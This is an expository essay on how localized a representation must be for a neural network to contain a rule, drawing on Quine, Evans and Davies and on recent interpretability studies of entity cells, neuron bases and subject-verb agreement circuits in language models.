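# How localizable must a representation be before we can say a neural network contains a rule?

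## What it means for a network to contain a rule

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple, connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are good enough, so nobody writes out the network's behaviour line by line. Researchers still often describe trained networks in terms of rules. They say that a language model, which continues a text one word at a time, "has" the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, the rule for carrying a digit in addition, or a rule against giving dangerous advice. A rule in this sense is a general pattern that links many inputs to outputs. The narrowest case is a single fact that people can ask for in many wordings, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

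Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes it true that a network contains a rule. Some hold that one identifiable part of the network must carry the rule. Others accept a pattern spread over many units, different mechanisms in different circumstances, or any correspondence between the rule and the network that gets causes and effects right. The dispute is about localizability, which is how small, fixed and identifiable the part of a network that carries a representation is, relative to a stated choice of parts. Philosophers of language had a version of this dispute about human speakers in the 1970s and 1980s, and much of the present vocabulary comes from them.

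### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The neurons' output values are called activations, and they change with the network's input.

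A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations, which together form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A direction in this space can combine many neurons, so moving along it may raise some activations slightly and lower others. A subspace is a set of such directions, and it usually involves many neurons. Researchers look at subspaces because the individual dimensions of an activation vector often have no clear interpretation, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, points out.

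Most current language models are transformers, whose structure Budding (2025) describes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. An embedding layer turns each word of the input into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, and a layer of ordinary neurons. Finally, the network gives the most likely next word, such as "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for picking out earlier words. Neurons, heads and layers are the network's components, which means they are built into it, unlike subspaces, which researchers have to find.

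### Conformity, guidance and explicit representation

Saying that a system has a rule can mean three things. The weakest is conformity, which means that the system's behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. A stronger claim is that the rule guides the system, which means that something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. The strongest is explicit representation, which means that the system contains and consults a statement of the rule that an informed observer could read.

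In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguishes behavior that "fits" a rule from behavior "guided" by it. Behavior fits a rule if the rule describes it truly, and is guided by the rule if the rule helps cause it. Quine imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys learning English, one from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences and that the boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars then fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who were taught it.

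Conforming to a rule is easy, since even falling stones conform to the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements match a complicated set of physical equations that the cyclist doesn't need to know.

Explicit representation is easiest to find in older, symbolic AI. Budding cites Cyc, an expert system with a knowledge base of hand-written rules. To answer a question, such a system retrieves the relevant rule, which then helps cause the answer. A neural network has no separate store of rules. Its weights determine how it processes an input, and individual weights generally do not correspond to individual rules.

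Quine recognised only the two ends of this range. He held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so he treated guidance and explicit representation as the same thing. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers claimed a position in between, in which native speakers are guided by grammatical rules they have never put into words. People who say that a neural network has a rule usually need that intermediate position too, because they mean more than that its outputs are right but don't mean that the rule is spelled out in the weights. Explicit knowledge of a rule does not guarantee guidance either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rules that helped someone learn a language to training wheels, which a cyclist needs at first and later takes off.

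### Quine's challenge

The intermediate position, that unstated rules guide the system, has a difficulty that the other two do not. Suppose that two sets of rules give the same result in every possible case, which Quine called being extensionally equivalent. If the system merely conforms to rules, it conforms to both sets, and there is nothing to decide. If one set is explicitly present in the system, an observer can check which. But someone who holds that unstated rules guide the system has to explain what makes one set the system's own and the other only a description.

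Quine considered two equivalent grammars, one that divides a sentence ABC into AB and C and another that divides it into A and BC. A follower of Chomsky holds that only one of these divisions is right for the speakers. Quine argued that asking the speakers would not help, because the linguists do not yet know what their own question means. They need a test of what counts as a real part, and the proposed test is to ask the speakers that same question.

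More behavioural testing can distinguish candidate rules only if they disagree on some input. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may match both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two. No such picture exists for extensionally equivalent rules. Even when one exists, the result shows which rule better describes the network's behaviour, but not what inside the network produces it.

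Quine saw some hope of solving the problem. He wanted the claim that speakers are guided by unstated rules to be tied to observable evidence beyond judgments of which sentences are grammatical, since the rival grammars agree on those. He suggested that a speaker's readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences might provide that evidence. He considered the claim obscure without such a criterion.

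### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered such a criterion in reply to Crispin Wright, who had raised a similar doubt about theories of meaning. Wright argued that if having a theory amounts to behaving as the theory describes, then speakers have every equivalent theory at once, including theories on which their sentences have no structure.

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Evans (1981) describes a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. *Fa* means that John is bald, *Fb* means that Harry is bald, and *Ga* means that John is happy.

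One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence as an unanalysed whole. The other theory is structured. It has an axiom for each name (*a* denotes John), an axiom for each predicate (an object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald), and one axiom for combining them (a sentence is true if and only if the object its name denotes satisfies its predicate). These 21 axioms entail all 100 axioms on the list.

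Later discussions also use a version with 20 axioms. The philosophy blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains that this version folds the combining axiom into the ten predicate axioms, so that the axiom for *F* directly gives the truth condition of *F* with any name. The British philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether "a 5% difference" could matter. He thought it could, because the two structured theories lead to different patterns when a speaker revises an axiom. The 20 axioms for individual words are enough for the contrast between list and structure.

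All three theories fit a competent speaker perfectly, so Evans chose between them by looking at what causes the speaker's responses. A speaker has the list theory if 100 separate dispositions underlie the speaker's understanding, one for each sentence. A speaker has the structured theory if there are twenty internal states, one for each word, and the response to each sentence is caused by two of them acting together, with each state helping to cause the responses to ten sentences. Evans insisted on a full-blooded sense of "disposition", in which a speaker is disposed to take sentences with *a* as being about John only if a single state of the speaker helps to explain every occasion on which this happens. Someone who had memorised the list would show the same regularity without having such a state.

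Davies generalised the idea by requiring that, where a theory derives many results from one axiom, the system have one internal factor that helps produce all the corresponding outputs. In a passage from 1990 that Budding quotes, Davies asks whether there is a "component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" behind the several transitions from input to output. If there is, the system has tacit knowledge of the rule, meaning that its causal structure mirrors the rule's structure even though it contains no explicit statement of the rule. Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations could meet his full set of conditions, but Budding argues that modern language models can.

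"Knowledge" is a contested technical term here. Evans denied that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as refusing the food, protecting a friend or killing an enemy, whereas a rat that once fell ill from the food merely avoids it. Tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's state, because it is used only in speaking and understanding. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that tacit knowledge is not knowledge at all. Whether a network has a common causal factor behind a family of outputs does not depend on whether the network knows or believes anything.

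### Telling the two theories apart

Evans thought that a causal account of comprehension, presumably a neurophysiological one, would settle the choice between the structured theory and the list theory by showing whether a common state underlies the understanding of all sentences that contain *a*. He had no such account, so he proposed indirect evidence. Suppose a speaker understands the 25 sentences built from the names *a* to *e* and the predicates *F* to *J*, and then learns what *Ff* and *Gf* mean, where *f* is a new name. If the speaker at once understands *Hf*, *If* and *Jf*, and no other new sentences, that is what the structured theory predicts, and the list theory gives no reason to expect it. Similarly, if a speaker who loses the ability to understand one sentence with *a* always loses it for every other sentence with *a*, a shared state is the natural explanation. Evans granted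 that a speaker's understanding of an unheard sentence makes the list theory extremely implausible but does not refute it.

Researchers can come much closer to the decisive test with an artificial network, because they can record any activation, set it to another value and run the network again. They mostly rely on two kinds of experiment.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what fails. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, lists the usual kinds. Zero ablation sets a part's activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets them to their values on another input. The survey notes that ablation measures how important a part is and does not aim to reveal how the parts are causally related.

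An interchange intervention replaces one of a network's internal states with the state it has on another input. The experimenter hypothesizes what the state represents, predicts from this what the output should be after the swap, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The state may be a component or a subspace. If it is a subspace, only the part of the activation vector that lies in it takes on the other input's value, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the prediction is correct. According to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, work by Geiger and colleagues from 2021 onwards made this accuracy a graded measure of faithfulness, meaning how well a proposed mechanism predicts what the network does under intervention. Asiaee places activation patching in a related line of work that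 relies on the same logic.

If a network trained on Evans's language has the structure of the 20-axiom theory, it has a state for the predicate *F*. Changing that state to stand for "tall" instead of "bald" changes the reading of ten sentences, *Fa* to *Fj*, and leaves the other ninety unchanged. If the network has memorised a list, changing the entry for *Fa* changes only that sentence. Budding draws the same contrast for a network that names the cities of tourist attractions. Intervening on a shared cause changes its answer to every question about the Eiffel Tower, while intervening on a memorised pair changes only one answer. This is the kind of observable difference Quine asked for, although the observations now include the effects of changing the network's internal states.

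An interchange intervention makes the test more precise. The experimenter runs the network on *Gb* ("Harry is happy"), records the supposed predicate state, and inserts it while the network processes *Fa* ("John is bald"). The structured theory predicts the output "John is happy", which is the meaning of neither input. A network with 100 separate entries has no predicate state to transfer, and replacing its entry for *Fa* with its entry for *Gb* changes the subject as well, giving "Harry is happy".

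Damage alone is a less reliable guide. Davies showed this with an invented case, recounted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* A speaker stores the plain list of 100 meanings in a memory of ten rows by ten columns, and two types of nutrient keep the memory cells working. When part of the supply fails, the speaker loses all the sentences with one name, or all those with one predicate. The structured theory predicts this pattern of loss, yet the speaker has only a list. The nutrients affect the cells regardless of what they hold. Davies therefore gave more weight to whether all ten sentences containing *F* change together when the speaker learns that *F* means something new.

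According to the blog post, this may not close the gap, since someone might construct a nutrient story for revision as well. The same doubt applies to experiments on networks. Interchange interventions give stronger evidence than ablations, because it is much harder to predict correctly by accident which new output will appear than which outputs will fail. But interchange interventions still test a hypothesis only on the inputs and internal states the experimenter chose.

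### How strict a requirement?

Evans and Davies require a common factor, but their definitions leave open how compact it must be. Evans remarked that we can say a group of phenomena has a common explanation without saying what the explanation is. The state behind *F* could be one neuron or a faint pattern across a whole layer. Researchers who study trained networks have therefore used requirements that vary widely in strictness. The requirements below run from strict to loose, as applied to the predicate *F* in a network trained on Evans's language.

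- One component. A particular neuron, attention head or layer carries the rule for *F*, and an experimenter can point to it.
- One fixed subspace. The rule may be spread over many neurons, as long as the same directions in the same layer carry it for all ten sentences.
- Several context-dependent mechanisms. The network may handle *F* in one way in statements and in another way in questions, or use different parts for different languages, so long as each mechanism produces the outputs that the rule requires.
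- Any causal mapping. It is enough that some function translates the network's internal states into the states of the structured theory, and that interventions on the network then have the effects that the theory predicts.
- Behaviour alone. The network gives the right meaning for all 100 sentences.

A single component and a fixed subspace both preserve the causal common factor, but the network's builders set the boundaries of a component, while training sets those of a subspace. If the mechanism can vary with context, the rule as a whole no longer has one cause, though each context may still have its own. Experimenters can miss this variation if they look only at averages. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the inputs by whether an interpretation predicts the effects of interchange interventions on them well, because a single accuracy figure for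 the whole set hides the difference.

The requirement of a causal mapping comes from the theory of causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model counts as a correct account of a more detailed system if it predicts the effects of interventions on that system. The alignment map is the function that translates the system's states into those of the simple model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes its formal definition from earlier work, which requires that the map reach every state of the simple model and that the interventions available on the system correspond to those available on the model. The definition does not require the map to be simple, and the paper warns that such maps may be highly entangled and provide little insight into the network's behaviour.

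A standard based only on behaviour is what Quine called "fitting". A memorised list meets it completely, so anyone who adopts this standard gives up the distinction that Evans set out to draw.

### Prediction, monitoring and correction

The choice of standard matters to people who rely on a description of what a network does, because a looser standard generally supports fewer predictions. It may not matter much to someone who only wants a short description.

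Prediction is the clearest case. Budding recalls an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It labelled pictures of horses correctly by responding to a watermark that all the horse pictures in the training set carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tests had not exposed the problem. Its users could have said that it had a rule for recognising horses, because it conformed to that rule on every picture anyone had tried, but it could have failed on the first horse without a watermark.

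Monitoring a rule depends on where the network represents it. Suppose an operator wants a warning whenever a language model applies, or fails to apply, some rule of conduct, and attaches a detector to the activations that seem to carry the rule. The detector covers every case if one fixed state carries the rule in every context. But if the model uses another mechanism in French, or in the middle of a long programming task, the detector can miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

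The same issue matters more when people try to correct a model. In another of Budding's examples, a model may have picked up from its training text that doctors are men, and she suggests that knowing where a network stores such information might help people to repair it. If one shared state produces the stereotype wherever it appears, changing that state corrects all of its effects. If the network holds something closer to a list, fixing one sentence leaves the others unchanged, but a test that repeats that sentence will still pass.

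## The strict view: one component carries the rule

The strict view holds that a network contains a rule only if one component carries it. On this view, a network whose outputs match the rule because of many scattered influences conforms to the rule but does not contain it. If one component did carry the rule, people could monitor and correct it in a single place.

Hardly anyone defends the view in exactly these words, so the case for it has to draw on several authors with slightly different aims. The first is Davies, who doubted that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge in the full sense.

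### Davies's argument

Davies developed his argument around 1990, when psychologists were using small neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism.

1. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if one mechanism helps to produce all the outputs that the rule covers. Davies called a process of this kind causally systematic.
2. A mechanism reacts to the physical properties of its inputs and has no access to their meanings. If one mechanism is to handle every input that falls under the rule, those inputs must share a physical property that sets it off.
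3. The shared property has to accompany the meaning that the rule is about. Davies called a physical property syntactic if it accompanies a meaning and also determines how the system processes the input.
4. In a network with distributed representations, each item is a pattern over many units. Inputs with a common meaning may have patterns that merely resemble one another, with no property that all of them share.
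5. Such a network is therefore not strictly causally systematic, and it is at best approximately correct to say that it has tacit knowledge of the rule.

A vending machine shows why the shared property matters. It cannot detect a coin's value, so it measures weight and diameter. One mechanism is enough for one-euro coins because they all have the same weight and diameter. If every town minted one-euro coins in its own shape, the machine would need a separate mechanism for each town. Written language also meets Davies's condition easily, since every sentence with the word "bald" contains the same four letters.

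For distributed networks, the standard example of a missing shared property comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who was defending connectionism. He imagined a network that represents a cup of coffee as a pattern over units that stand for small features, such as an upright container, a porcelain surface, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves the network's pattern for "coffee", roughly a hot, burnt-smelling brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction leaves something closer to dry brown granules for a can of coffee, and beans on a branch for a coffee tree. Smolensky concluded that "coffee" is a family of overlapping patterns that differ from context to context. He was content with that because he thought descriptions in terms of fixed symbols approximate what networks do, much as Newtonian mechanics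 approximates quantum mechanics.

Davies argued that if no single pattern stands for coffee, a mechanism for coffee has nothing constant to respond to, and a rule about coffee has no single cause. He inferred that if human thinking is strictly systematic, connectionist models of it face a serious problem.

Newtonian mechanics is only approximately correct, but we can rely on it to build bridges because physicists know where it breaks down. Saying that a network approximately has the rule for subject-verb agreement is less useful, because it tells us that the network will fail on some sentences without telling us which ones.

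The argument's weak point is its empirical claim about distributed networks. Smolensky chose the features in the coffee example himself to make a point, and did not take them from a trained network. A trained network might represent coffee by the same direction in activation space every time, while other directions vary with the cup, the can or the tree. All its coffee states would then share a physical property, even though no neuron was reserved for coffee. So Davies's argument, if sound, supports requiring one fixed carrier, but does not show that the carrier must be a component. Budding thinks that even one fixed carrier is too strict a requirement.

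### Processing, units and physical location

Davies saw that "one mechanism" can mean different things. A theory is modular if its axioms do separate jobs, so we can revise one without changing the others. Davies asked what it would take for a system to be modular in the same way, and found that the answer depends on the level of description. A processing-level description lists the system's operations, such as working out whether the subject of a sentence is singular, while a physiological description covers its cells and tissue. The usual description of a neural network, in terms of units, weights and activations, lies between the two.

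A system can have a module at the level of processing but none at the level of units. For example, a network might use the same operation in every sentence to work out whether the subject is singular or plural, but carry out that operation through small contributions from thousands of neurons, each of which also takes part in many other operations. Davies thought that connectionist networks characteristically depart from modularity at the level of units, and he linked this to their lack of syntactic properties.

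Physical location is a separate question. Engineers often split a single layer of a language model across several chips, and they can move the whole model to other machines without changing what it computes.

A strict localist therefore has no reason to insist on one physical place. A requirement at the processing level would be too weak, because anyone who says that a network has a rule is already making a claim about its processing, and the strict localist wants independent evidence for that claim. That leaves the level of units, where the parts exist before anyone interprets them. If a researcher says that a certain neuron in the second layer carries a rule, other people can find that neuron and test the claim by switching it off. A subspace is easier to fit to the data, since the researcher can search through a vast number of directions until one works.

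A whole layer with thousands of neurons is also a built-in component, so the claim that some layer carries the agreement rule could be true and still tell us very little. The strict view is informative only if the component is small, which in practice means a neuron or an attention head.

### Discrete beliefs and dedicated units

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a related demand about beliefs. They argued that in everyday explanations, a belief is a functionally discrete state. A person can gain or lose one belief and keep nearly all the others, and if two beliefs could each explain an action, it makes sense to ask which of them did. In one of their examples, Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that she can speak to her research assistant there. Both beliefs give her a reason to go, but she may have gone only because of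 the e-mail.

To show that a network might have no such states, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small one, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, to judge whether 16 simple statements were true or false, including "Dogs have fur". They trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. Both networks learned to accept that dogs have fur, but the researchers found no part of either network that stored this item, and no shared feature of the weights that could count as the belief. Each answer depended on weights that also helped to produce the other answers. The researchers concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them.

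The same question arises for rules. Suppose a language model continues "the keys" with "are". The agreement rule may have produced the verb, or the model may have memorised a common phrase. There is a fact about which happened if the rule is a discrete state that can be active on one occasion and idle on another, but there may be no such fact if every weight takes part in every answer. A safety team likewise wants to know whether a model refused a request because of a rule against dangerous advice or because of an accidental feature of the wording. This is perhaps the best reason to want a discrete carrier, but the carrier need not be a single component, since a subspace can also be active on one input and inactive on the next. The network with four hidden units had little room to store its 16 answers separately, so it is weak evidence about networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

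Psychologists have their own version of the strict view, called localism, which requires dedicated units. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, defines a localist model of, say, word recognition as one in which each familiar word has at least one unit that reaches its highest activation for that word. This definition is more permissive than the label suggests. A word may have several such units, which protects the system against the loss of one, and other parts of the model may use distributed representations. In a brain, a "unit" may be a group of cells.

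Page warns that neurons dedicated to single faces can produce results that look like evidence for a distributed code. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that were looking at faces. The number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of neurons they analysed, and they concluded that the brain's code for faces was "truly distributed". Page replies that a cell dedicated to his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell would therefore help an observer tell those two apart, although it is dedicated to neither. Page also simulated a network with dedicated units for faces and found the same exponential growth.

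So being able to read a piece of information from many neurons does not rule out a neuron dedicated to it. But Page's criterion concerns only what a unit responds to, and a claim that a network contains a rule also concerns what the unit causes. His examples are words and faces, which are individual items, whereas a rule connects items.

### Schröder's objection

The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion puts look-up tables and distributed networks in the same class, although they work very differently. A look-up table, like Evans's list of 100 axioms, is not causally systematic because its answers have no common mechanism. By Davies's reasoning, a distributed network is not strictly systematic either. Unlike a table, however, a network produces its answers from shared weights, so training it on one sentence usually changes how it handles similar ones, and it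 can often handle sentences it was not trained on.

Davies could answer part of this. He allowed that a description in terms of tacit knowledge may be approximately true of a network, and it is not even approximately true of a table. But the difference between the two then depends entirely on what counts as "approximately true", which his criterion does not explain.

Schröder proposed changing the criterion. His version of causal systematicity draws on the idea that one physical state can underlie several dispositions. The crystal structure of a diamond, for instance, makes it both hard and a good conductor of heat. In a network, one set of weights might underlie the disposition to respond correctly to each of many sentences, though no portion of the weights belongs to a particular rule. A table would still fail the test, because each of its entries underlies a single response.

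The repair gives up much of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon wanted. If the same weights underlie all the rules that a network follows, it may be impossible to say which of two rules caused a given output. Schröder accepted this, and suggested that a single implicit rule could be psychologically real without being a cause. A strict localist will think that this makes it too easy for a rule to count as real. The localist has a point for anyone who wants to know what will happen when an engineer changes part of a network, since the engineer has nothing to change if a rule has no effects of its own.

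### Neurons for people and places

Davies and his critics mostly had to argue about imagined networks or small ones they built themselves. Researchers can now look for dedicated units in large language models, and they have found more than many people in the field expected.

The most direct search is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), which looked for neurons dedicated to particular entities, such as Barack Obama or Paris. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one's grandmother. They gave seven language models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 well-known entities. For each neuron, they measured how far its activation on an entity's prompts deviated from its usual level. They then divided the square of the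 average deviation by the spread of the deviations across prompts, so a neuron scored highly if it responded strongly and consistently. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in the first six.

They then tested whether the candidates mattered. In one experiment, they multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind.

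In another experiment, they replaced the entity's name in a question with the letter X, gave the model an average "entity" state at that position, and then activated a single neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. With the right neuron active, the correct answer began with one of the model's five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) in 63.3% of cases. With another entity's neuron active, or with none, the figure was 1.8%. Activating more than one neuron hardly helped, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 with several. The neuron that ranked highest for Obama's name also ranked highest for most misspellings of it, and the neuron for Paris ranked highest for the city's name in several languages.

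These results fit the condition Evans and Davies set for names. One state helps produce the answers to different questions about Obama, and disturbing it affects those answers but not answers about Trump. An entity cell is therefore more general than a single fact but less general than a rule of grammar.

Several details weaken the result. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 makes it push the network in the opposite direction, so a model that fails under this treatment might still have succeeded with the neuron switched off. Yona and colleagues tested only two questions per entity and chose the strength of the injected activation separately for each one, which they admit may make the results look stronger than they are. Effects in the other six models were weaker and less consistent, although the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has nearly the same cells.

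The published list of cells also contains some odd pairs. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In each pair, both names end in the same word, and the procedure measured activations at the end of the name. Some of the cells may therefore respond to a word more than to the thing it names.

Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to factual knowledge distributed elsewhere in the network, so even a perfect entity cell would not store the facts about its entity. Activating the Obama cell makes the model answer as if the question were about Obama, but other parts of the network must supply his wife's name.

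### One job per neuron, one neuron per job

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that most researchers were largely mistaken in their long-held view that single neurons are hard to interpret because networks combine unrelated concepts in them, a hypothesis known as superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main role, and about another 7% had two related roles.

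On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay had established. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people so far understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processing.

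Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a selection of specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest, though some were mixed. The team also wrote a short description of each neuron's role. Given this description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

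The strict view requires each job to be done by a single neuron. Even if all of this is right and nearly every neuron has only one job, a job may still take many neurons, just as a company in which each employee has a single task may need fifty employees to build a car.

Two further studies suggest that the jobs are spread out. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures show that a prediction normally depends on a very large number of neurons at once. They do not show how many neurons a rule takes, because most of these neurons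 presumably have nothing to do with any one rule.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe facts as distributed but still readable. A single fact is the narrowest case of a rule, so if even a fact usually depends on many neurons, a general rule is unlikely to need only one.

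Neurons for concepts do not constitute a rule either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Such a neuron could help an operator monitor a model. But a rule against giving harmful advice would have to connect detecting harm to refusing, and a neuron that detects harmful text may be equally active when the model complies.

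### Neurons for a rule

The closest thing to a direct test of the strict view on a rule is a study of subject-verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 neurons, four types of unfinished sentences. These ranged from simple ones, such as "The parents", to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each sentence they measured *m*, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

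They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on *m*, using up to 300 sentence pairs of each type, and kept the top ones as a candidate circuit, meaning a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. On 40 new pairs they set all the other neurons to their average activations and computed

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit working − *m* with no neurons working) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with no neurons working).

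A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The reverse test sets the circuit's neurons to their average values and leaves the other neurons unchanged. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the value should then fall to 0. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to both ideal values.

Two hundred neurons are fewer than one in two thousand of the model's neurons, so agreement is far more concentrated here than one would expect from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's small networks, but 200 is still far more than the single component the strict view requires. Arora and colleagues also selected a separate circuit for each type of sentence and averaged the results, so the figure does not show that the same 200 neurons handle all four types. The test also left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

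The same study contains one case that could support the strict view. The researchers asked a version of the model 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. One neuron in layer 23 seemed to make the model name a capital. Changing this neuron's activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from Austin to Texas. The neuron affects many inputs in the same way, as a component that carries a rule should.

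But the layer 23 neuron cannot be the whole rule that takes a state to its capital, because something else has to supply the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. For the Dallas question alone, the researchers traced a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with clear roles, and four of those, including the one in layer 23, served to prompt a capital. A single neuron can evidently switch on a step in the model's reasoning without carrying out the step by itself.

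Taken literally, the strict view implies that Llama 3.1 8B does not have the rule of subject-verb agreement, even though 200 of its neurons, a tiny fraction, largely control how well it follows that rule. A localist could avoid this conclusion by counting the 200 neurons together as one component. But the network's designers did not build those neurons as a unit. Researchers had to search for them, as they have to search for a subspace, so the localist loses the advantage of relying on parts that exist before anyone interprets them.

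## The distributed view: one fixed pattern carries the rule

The distributed view allows a rule to be spread over many neurons, as long as the same pattern carries it every time. For example, a network has the rule of subject-verb agreement if one fixed pattern or subspace encodes whether the subject is singular or plural and helps produce the verb in every sentence the rule covers. The verbs must still have a common cause within the network, but that cause need not be a built-in component.

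Many distributed mechanisms still fail the test. Smolensky's imagined network would fail because its pattern for coffee changed with the context, and so would a model that used different neurons for agreement in each type of sentence. A defender of the view has to show that trained networks contain fixed patterns and that these patterns cause the outputs.

### Patterns over shared units

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made the classic case for this view in *Distributed Representations* (1986). They contrasted local representation, which gives each entity its own unit, with distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. They thought mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules in the brain, but two mental images would be different patterns over the same units. They called this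 "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

Part of their argument was about efficiency. Suppose a network has *n* units to record an item with *k* continuous properties, such as position and size, and each unit responds to any item whose properties lie within a distance *r* of a particular set of values. The group's precision is then proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). With six properties, doubling *r* makes the code 32 times as precise. Each unit becomes less selective, but more units respond to each item, and the combination of active units narrows down its properties. The method fails when many items are present at once, because their patterns merge.

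The other part concerned generalization, which bears directly on rules. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions. Hinton and his co-authors wrote that to separate facts about apes in general from facts about chimpanzees alone, a network needs part of the pattern to be identical for all apes, not just similar. It can then attach facts about apes in general to that identical part. This is the constant property that Davies later said distributed networks might lack.

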